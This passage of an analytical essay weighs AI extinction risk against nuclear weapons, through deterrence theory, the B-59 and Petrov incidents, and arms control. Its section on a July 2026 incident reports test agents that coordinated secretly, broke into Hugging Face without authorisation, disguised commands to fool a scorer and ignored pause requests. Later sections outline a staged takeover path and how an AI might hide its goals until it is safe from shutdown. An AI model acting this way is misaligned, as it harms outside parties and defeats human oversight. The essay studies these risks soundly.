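Rodriguez calculates that if 80 scattered groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that the danger strikes once, so it does not cover something that could return to the surviving groups with the same 90% chance of wiping out each one every time.

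| Attempts | Chance that a given group survives | Chance that all 80 die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 92% |

Scattering protects people much better from a single attack than from repeated attacks. The table assumes a system that can reach every group, and it is too pessimistic if the groups that survive the first attempt are the best hidden. A second wave of a virus would usually do less damage than the first, because many survivors would be immune.

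Like the more worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament, Soares doesn't think an AI would need to hunt anyone. If AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, he tells Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, "we tend to die as a side effect". On this account, AI would endanger people much as a nuclear winter would, by changing conditions everywhere at once. But soot falls out of the sky within about a decade, while an industry run by machines could keep going. The AI would need to control industry on a planetary scale, so the argument depends on how it could gain that control.

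### Effects that nobody can calculate

Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Soares says that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", meaning that engineers write the training process but do not understand what it produces. He recalls that when ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could not find and delete the line of code responsible, so it told the system to stop, which largely did not work.

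The contrast holds better for bombs than for nuclear war, because the soot and famine from a large war are far less certain than the explosions. But even bombs have surprised their designers. In the 1954 test Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because the designers had misjudged how one of its ingredients would react.

Harari goes further than Soares and says that a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. This makes AI unpredictable by definition, and a definition cannot show that AI is dangerous. An unpredictable system might also turn out to be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares need the more specific claim that people can predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, a person playing a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be fairly sure of losing. The comparison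 supports their argument only if the AI's goal conflicts with human survival, as the chess program's goal conflicts with its opponent's.

This argument does not require AI to be conscious. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by MIRI, the research institute that Soares heads, calls it a misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of "something murky" about agents or self-awareness. It says the danger lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is hard to reach. A critic could therefore answer the argument by showing that a system could not carry out such plans, but not by showing that it has no feelings.

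### Nuclear forces as systems

The slogan that warheads do not decide compares one part of a nuclear force with a whole AI system. A stored AI model decides nothing either, since it is a file of numbers until somebody runs it. A nuclear force includes people, sensors, communications and procedures, and it can fail even if every warhead works as intended and nobody wants a war.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the best-known case of partly automated retaliation. It entered service in the mid-1980s to make a counterattack possible even after a first strike had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. As usually described, the leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that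 transmitted firing orders to the surviving missiles.

If the sensors and the communications had failed together, and the officers had trusted what the equipment showed, such a system might have begun a war that nobody chose. AI is therefore not the only technology that could kill people without anyone wanting it to. But Perimeter had none of the other features of agency. It could not have invented another way to reach the missiles if its rockets had failed, or looked for survivors afterwards. The objection doesn't show that nuclear forces would adapt or persist as a goal-directed AI might.

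In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even flawless management could not prevent unexpected breakdowns in complex systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies his idea to AI and draws a fairly hopeful lesson. Morris's worm led to an emergency response team, announced five weeks later, though the network around it took until about 2005 to build. Perrow himself wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning dangerous technologies.

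Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity has only one chance to get superintelligence right, whereas when a power plant explodes, other people can learn from it. Learning from small accidents helps until one is too large to recover from. The same is true of nuclear war, since nobody can practise a full exchange and then correct the mistakes.

### People in control, and people responsible

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI must become an independent power. They regard it as a normal technology that people and organisations can keep under control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their original essay, says they expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI, and quotes them as finding superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, the threat described in the four points about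 ability may never arise in that form.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, says that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. It calls for investment in better methods, in tools that put known methods into practice, and in organisations that will use them. It is "cautiously optimistic" that control can then keep up. It agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that control is not automatic, but disagrees with them about whether the usual mixture of research, rules and repair can provide it.

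Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The first reports of the July break-in show why. OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, but OpenAI had chosen the test, the safeguards and the number of agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

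Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that a company can be responsible for models it does not fully control. That seems right. When a dog bites a visitor, the owner has to pay, even though the dog did the biting. The objection is a good reason to hold companies to account, but it isn't evidence of how much damage their systems could do.

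### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

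The agents had to find hidden pieces of text by breaking into programs. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that came up on the agents' message board during the attack. Early reports said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

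The later investigation revised that account. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, describes what she learned in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers, but they had concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores.

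This is strong evidence of unauthorised action, because people instructed the agents to attack software but did not choose Hugging Face as the target. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and kept reasoning about how to reach its goal. Another paused over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO".

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Refusals protect people less here than in a nuclear chain of command, where one officer who refuses may stop a launch. If 1,200 independent agents each had only a 1% chance of attacking, the chance that none would attack would be about 1 in 170,000. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so the real odds would be less extreme, but the few that refused still could not stop the rest.

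The incident is also some evidence that the agents could adapt. In early July OpenAI's security team closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service the agents had been using, which happened to erase an earlier message board. By 8 July agents had made a new board and found another way onto the internet, which Morris's worm could not have done. However, the people in charge of the repair did not know what the board was for, so the agents were not outwitting defenders who understood what was happening.

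More worryingly, Cotra's team found that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the disguised commands could also mislead people who read the transcripts to investigate the agents.

Critics can point out that the agents faced few safeguards. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted them and that they were following a logical path, not "hacking". The first claim is largely right. OpenAI admits that it had left out protections that it gives its public products. It found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with its public settings in place. It also says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran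 these tests itself after the event, but Narayanan and Kapoor also think that known methods would have prevented the incident. Higgins's second claim is hard to accept, because the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to enter another company's servers.

The July break-in was one of several such incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its agents had hacked other companies, and that Meta disclosed one. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code used across the industry, though it called the RubyGems actions "benign".

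### From a break-in to extinction

The damage at Hugging Face was limited. According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security firm Recorded Future, the company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. It found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. Recorded Future adds that the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people.

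The agents also depended on OpenAI for their computers and electricity, and they had no factories, power stations or weapons. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and began stopping the tests. The agents were not a single disciplined force, since they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. They were trying to pass a test, which gave them no reason to harm people on a large scale.

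Cotra nevertheless wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved, in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit. She was not giving a 50% probability. Her path to a takeover has several further steps:

- Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
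- They draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
- The company hands over so much work that the hidden operation comes to control it.
- Governments and armies grow dependent on the same systems, and the agents seize power.

She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Being halfway along a path can therefore mean much less than a 50% chance of reaching the end. Even if the agents took over, extinction would also require them to kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect.

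The agents in July made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. A later group might therefore get further before anybody noticed. But the last two steps depend heavily on what people do, because a company has to delegate the work and a government has to connect its army to the systems.

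## Deterrence and the close calls of 1962 and 1983

Since the 1950s, governments have relied mainly on the threat of unacceptable retaliation, known as deterrence, to avoid nuclear war. Many people who rank nuclear weapons below AI think deterrence restrains governments but would not restrain an AI.

### How deterrence works

Suppose a country has 400 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. Twenty are left, and if each can destroy a city, the attacker stands to lose twenty cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. It depends on how many weapons would survive, so a large arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one attack is a poor deterrent. Such an arsenal is also dangerous in a crisis, because its owner has a reason to fire first.

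The superpowers were closer to that position in 1962 than later. Cold War historian Sergey Radchenko writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nuclear forces, especially Soviet ones, were then unreliable and vulnerable to attack. Both countries later put missiles in hardened silos and in nuclear-powered submarines that were hard for an enemy to find.

The threat must also be credible, which is difficult because retaliating would not bring back the dead. But the attacker doesn't have to be certain of retaliation to be deterred. If an attack would gain the attacker 1 unit of value and retaliation would destroy 100, the attacker should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1%.

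Deterrence works only on leaders who care whether their country is destroyed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader in 1962, had lost a son in the Second World War and believed that any nuclear war would be suicidal. When Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike on the United States, Khrushchev was horrified and said that "revolutionary passion" had blinded Castro.

Yudkowsky and Soares list leaders' fear for themselves and their families as one of ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. The argument is that this fear gives every nuclear-armed government a strong reason to hold back, and that it has worked since 1945. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its makers intended, has no cities or children to lose, so nothing comparable restrains it. Two Cold War incidents, in 1962 and 1983, cast some doubt on the claim about nuclear weapons.

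### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Drent (2003) points out in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that the American commanders who hunted the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

President Kennedy had announced a naval blockade to stop more weapons from reaching Cuba. On 24 October the US Navy specified that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to tell a submarine to surface. The State Department passed this on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains say they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified documents. The captains heard explosions and had to guess what the signal meant.

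By 27 October, American ships had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was at least 45°C, and carbon dioxide was building up. Witnesses disagree about what happened next.

Vadim Orlov led the radio-intercept team aboard the submarine. According to *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the submarine was still under water after about four hours of explosions, officers were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. By Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted two colleagues, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

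Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky climbed the conning tower into searchlights and gunfire and thought he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

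Arkhipov described the night at a Moscow conference in 1997, after Savitsky's death. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that an aircraft's searchlights blinded the captain so badly that he physically could not give orders, and that by the time he could see again, the plane was clearly firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not describe any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or any part he had played in stopping one. He had a motive for playing down the incident, because he was furious with the newspaper that had broken the story and thought it was trying to discredit the Soviet armed forces. Even so, he said that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that nobody below would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them.

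It isn't clear who could authorise a nuclear launch. Drent compares two books on this point. In the Russian one, only the Minister of Defence could authorise it, while in the American one, the navy's commander permitted a launch if the Americans attacked. Drent finds the American version less credible, partly because it relies on imagined dialogue. The National Security Archive also reports spoken instructions to fire if an attack holed the hull. In many retellings, three officers aboard also had to agree. In Orlov's account, Savitsky consulted two others, but Orlov does not say that he needed their consent.

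When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that the difficult conditions might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. But Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, found many contradictions among nine published accounts. He argues that nobody aboard deserves to be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful ending was not due to luck. Radchenko also thinks nuclear war was very unlikely to start there.

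The sceptics are probably right that B-59 was several steps from a world war. Somebody would have had to pass on the order and fire the torpedo, and Kennedy would have had to respond with more than an attack on the submarine. Still, deterrence only weakly restrained Savitsky. Khrushchev feared a nuclear war, and on 22 October Moscow had apparently forbidden its troops in Cuba to use nuclear weapons, but Savitsky was out of contact. The threat of death also could not deter him if he thought he was about to die anyway, and Orlov remembers him shouting, "We will die but we will sink them all".

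### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. Relations with the United States were unusually bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. According to Physics Today, the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The screen displayed "LAUNCH", which *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) describes as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation.

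Petrov reported the alarm as false. According to Chatham House, he was partly following a gut feeling, and he knew from experience that the warning system was patchy. Some of the officers on duty also reasoned from deterrence: they doubted that the United States would begin a war with a single missile, which could not have stopped the Soviet Union from striking back.

The likely cause was sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected infrared light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds would then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, according to an analysis on armscontrol.ru.

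It is doubtful that the alarm nearly led to nuclear war, as *Physics Today* says it did. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the alarm went up the chain automatically. Soviet forces were also organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so their commanders would almost certainly have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Chatham House says, more modestly, that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command readying the forces to receive a launch order. Nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack during a tense month, with the forces on alert.

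Second-strike capability made a false alarm less dangerous because the Soviet Union expected some of its weapons to survive an attack and could wait before responding. The United States, by contrast, kept the option of launching on warning. In 1979 computer errors caused warnings of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles at several American headquarters. Crews prepared nuclear bombers for launch before radar and satellites showed there was no attack, according to the National Security Archive.

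### Waltz, Sagan and Pelopidas

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave the most confident defence of deterrence in his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because nobody can mistake how destructive a war would be. A government facing nuclear retaliation cannot hope for a quick victory, as governments could in 1914. Waltz thought that a few weapons likely to survive an attack would be enough for deterrence, and that the world might even be safer if more countries slowly acquired them. If deterrence did fail, he expected a few explosions to shock everyone into ending the fighting quickly.

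Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objected that large organisations, rather than leaders, handle the weapons, and that these organisations have their own routines, rivalries and reasons to hide mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he applied Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems to the American nuclear forces and found a long series of mishaps. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, because of faulty wiring, the alarm sounded as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

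The alarm was a safety measure, which supports Sagan's claim that adding safeguards to a complicated system can create new ways for it to fail. B-59 also fits his account of organisations, which can hardly learn from accidents that go unreported. The National Security Archive notes that the draft report the submarine commanders wrote for Moscow in December 1962 leaves out the incident.

Waltz's supporters can answer that none of these mishaps caused a war. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks this reply leads to overconfidence. He argues that some crises ended well through luck, meaning that attempts at control had failed or had nothing to do with the result. If officials credit good management every time, they will take greater risks in the next crisis. Historians have moved some way towards his view. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how early accounts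 credited Kennedy's brilliant management, while later ones found miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

In Ketov's account, Arkhipov's calm came from training and character, but the man with the signal lamp was standing in the way by chance.

Waltz explains fairly well why no leader has chosen a nuclear war since 1945, but Sagan and Pelopidas are more persuasive about wars that could start without anyone choosing them. The many improvements since 1962 include secure communications and a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and Radchenko considers an unauthorised launch "practically unthinkable" today. He is less sure about leaders. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both lived through a world war, but Vladimir Putin has not. When asked whether he could imagine himself in Khrushchev's place, Putin said he could not "under any circumstances".

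### What 81 quiet years are worth

No country has attacked with nuclear weapons in the 81 years since 1945. By the rule of three, which some forecasters used in the 2022 tournament, that record is compatible with a yearly chance of attack of up to about 3.7% (3 divided by 81). The count starts just after Nagasaki, so it leaves out the only war in which a country used nuclear weapons.

Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* recommends asking for the chance of nuclear war per year, because even 0.1% a year adds up to roughly 10% over a century. The table repeats the calculation for higher yearly rates. Its last column divides Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war by the chance of a war, assuming for simplicity that his estimate covers only extinction.

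| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years | Conditional extinction probability needed for Ord's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% | 0.16% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% | 0.10% |

The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is about 44% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 92% if it is 0.1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should therefore now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Yet the higher rate makes a nuclear war this century more likely than not, while the lower rate makes one unlikely.

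Forecasters' figures fall between them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the tournament's participants how likely a nuclear weapon was to kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 4%, or about 0.5% a year over eight years. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 40%.

Close calls might add information that the quiet years lack. Some of the tournament's forecasters listed them and estimated the probability that each would have ended in war, but the result depends almost entirely on those estimates. Ten incidents with a 1% risk each would have about a 10% chance of leading to war, while ten with a 20% risk would have about an 89% chance. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who studied the Cuban crisis in detail, concluded that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten crises that severe. If "not much chance" means one in ten,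 each crisis would carry a risk of about 21%. A reader persuaded by Voorhees would choose a much lower figure, at least for the part played by B-59. The list is also incomplete, since the submariners kept their story quiet for more than thirty years and other incidents may still be secret.

None of this does much to weaken Ord's ranking, which rests mainly on the belief that some people would survive a nuclear war, not on deterrence. If the yearly chance of war is 1%, the table gives a 0.16% chance that a war would kill everyone. Even if deterrence failed completely and a war this century were certain, the extinction risk would therefore rise only from 0.1% to 0.16%, still far below his 10% for AI. If the yearly chance stayed at 1% but a war had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk would be 6.3%, much closer to his figure for AI.

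Deterrence matters more to the ranking for someone who thinks AI is less likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If they had put it at about 21%, and had still thought such a catastrophe equally unlikely to cause extinction, their estimate of extinction risk from nuclear weapons would have matched their estimate for AI.

The record is also weak evidence because only survivors can inspect it. If a thousand planets had each had nuclear weapons for 81 years, with a 1% risk of nuclear war every year, about 440 would have had no such war. If every war killed everyone, any surviving historians would find no nuclear war in their past, even if the yearly risk were 10%. They could therefore learn nothing about the rate from their clean record. Some philosophers reply that being alive to ask is evidence of a low rate, since safe planets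 have more people on them, but the dispute is unsettled.

This effect is weaker if nuclear wars leave survivors. If an eighth of a planet's people lived through a war, they would remember it, so a clean record on another planet would again be some evidence that the risk there was low. The 81 years without a nuclear war are therefore reasonable evidence about the risk of wars that kill millions, but almost useless for judging the risk of wars that kill everyone.

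### Deterring the people who build AI

Advocates also infer that nothing comparable to nuclear deterrence restrains AI. An AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too, but deterrence depends on what people expect. A leader who orders a nuclear strike knows what the bomb will do, while a developer may sincerely believe that the system is safe, or that a rival's would be worse.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that governments will reason in the same way. They recall that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think officials afraid of falling behind in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

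"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence between states called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The danger the paper describes begins when AI systems take over AI research. If one system could work at 100 times human speed and a government ran 10,000 copies, it would have the equivalent of a million researchers. The project might then run out of control and endanger everyone, or it might succeed and let its owner dominate every other country. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

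They could do so in escalating steps:

- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting the data.
- Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power station.
- The attacker threatens other targets, or the conflict widens.

If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could interfere throughout. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend agreeing in advance on what each step means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections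 so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

An advantage of the proposal is that it does not rely on trust. Governments also don't have to accept that superintelligence would escape control, since fear of a rival's success is enough motivation. But its differences from nuclear deterrence make it less stable.

Nuclear and AI deterrence differ in what would trigger a response. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and Soviet commanders in 1983 could have waited for one. No such clear signal shows when a rival's AI project has become intolerable, and a government that waits for proof may find that the rival has already won. It would then have nothing left to retaliate with, so it has no equivalent of a second-strike capability against a completed superintelligence. Like a country with vulnerable missiles, it therefore has strong reason to act early and on poor information.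 A spy's mistaken report about a training run could cause a false alarm, as sunlight on clouds did for the Soviets, and leave less time for someone like Stanislav Petrov to question it.

Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they also favour attacks that pass for ordinary technical failures, because those cause less diplomatic damage. Such attacks could delay a project, but they would not deter a government that blamed its own engineers for the failure. It would try again, perhaps with copies of the work stored elsewhere.

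The most serious objection to MAIM's upper steps is that bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want better cyberweapons so that governments can avoid them. If cyberattacks failed, though, the threat would work only if the attacker were willing to escalate. MAIM would then reduce the danger from AI partly by increasing the risk of nuclear war.

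### Deterring an AI system

MAIM is meant to restrain governments and the companies they control, so even a perfect version would not restrain a superintelligence that somebody had already built.

In principle, a threat can deter an AI system. Almost any goal is easier to pursue while running than while switched off, so a system might behave well if it expected its makers to detect misconduct and shut it down, even if it had no fear of death. But it would have to believe the threat and be unable to escape it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that spreads copies of itself across data centres. Destroying one copy would do it little harm, much as losing one silo does little harm to a country with submarines at sea.

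The threat also gives an AI system a reason to remove whatever makes it vulnerable. Nuclear rivals have the same incentive, but after decades of trying, neither has found a way to disarm the other. A system much more capable than its makers might succeed, and until then they couldn't tell from its good behaviour whether it shared their goals or was waiting until they could no longer threaten it. Deterrence could therefore restrain an AI that is still weak enough to lose a fight, but that protection is narrower than what governments have against one another.

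## Arms control from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, told Fox News that "we know how to control nuclear weapons" but do not yet know how to control AI. He also said, according to NDTV, that countries must cooperate on AI because racing to build it would be a worse disaster than anything people have done. So he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons but wants governments to do roughly what they did to control those weapons, though how well they succeeded depends on what one means by control.

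### Two meanings of control

A government has technical control over a warhead if the warhead explodes when, and only when, the government orders it to. Political control means that governments agree to limit who may have the weapons and how many, and then keep to those limits. A country could have perfect technical control of 50,000 warheads during an unlimited arms race, when there is no political control.

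Coxon is largely right in the technical sense. No warhead has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and many carry coded locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without the code from arming them. The weak points are the people and procedures around the warhead. The danger aboard B-59 was that the crew might choose to fire the torpedo, which would have worked as they intended.

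Nobody yet knows how to get this kind of control over a superintelligence. Hubinger, the Anthropic safety executive who backed Coxon, said the company does not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI surpassing human abilities would obey its creators, though he called the risk from current models low. A coded lock is also a poor model for such control, since it works partly because a warhead does not try to open it.

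Political control matters more if owners cannot control their superintelligences, because a single project anywhere might then endanger everyone. An agreement would have to restrain every country able to build a superintelligence. If owners could control them, governments would mainly have to worry about misuse and war, as they do with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at political control of nuclear weapons was also the first, the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The physicist Niels Bohr had already appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the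 nuclear record, several of which start in the 1940s. Two of the scholars it covers, Zaidi and Dafoe, describe the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also attribute its failure to the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring.

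The Baruch Plan's failure is the most discouraging episode for anyone who hopes to ban superintelligence before it exists. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and it had very few, so an agreement would have required less disarmament than at any time since. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is only one case. A later proposal could also try to avoid what caused the plan to fail. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from it that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

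### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next large agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, required much less. It recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and the five promise to move towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

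India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have nuclear weapons too. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the four countries' combined arsenals at about 510 warheads, or 4% of the world's total. Nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty, so its effect is hard to measure. But a total of nine looks like a considerable success, given that dozens of countries could have tried over the decades.

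The world has survived four exceptions to the rule against new nuclear powers. If Coxon is right about the danger of superintelligence, a similar record would not count as a success there, because an agreement against a technology that nobody could control might fail after a single exception.

The five are also neglecting their side of the bargain. The treaty's members review it every few years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed final document, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Diplomats said in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over whether the text should fault Iran. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the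 Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. Such failures do not cancel any member's obligations, and both disputes grew out of wars rather than the treaty's terms. But the institute's director, Karim Haggag, expects the treaty to lose legitimacy as the nuclear powers modernise their arsenals.

### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the number of warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Of the remaining warheads, Russia has 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370 and the United Kingdom 225.

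The fall in warhead numbers is the strongest evidence for political control, but treaties account for only part of it. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' arsenals, was signed in 1972, and the number of warheads kept rising for another fourteen years. Two later agreements achieved more. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated an entire category of missiles, and START I required large cuts in 1991. Kristensen and colleagues observe that the overwhelming majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit current or recent agreements. By then the Cold War had ended, and both countries had far more weapons than they had a use for.

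Some of the reduction is also easy to reverse. The United States keeps roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at a plant in Texas. The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. About 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles for possible use, roughly 130 more than a year before, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The other 2,400 or so are awaiting dismantlement. Once they are gone, the total will rise with the stockpiles.

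The risk of extinction depends more on how many weapons remain than on the percentage cut. The largest war in the famine study by Xia's team used 4,400 weapons on cities, and the usable stockpile is more than twice that. Four decades of reductions have made a war on the scale of the 1986 arsenals impossible for now, but enough weapons remain to fight the largest war in the study.

### The end of New START

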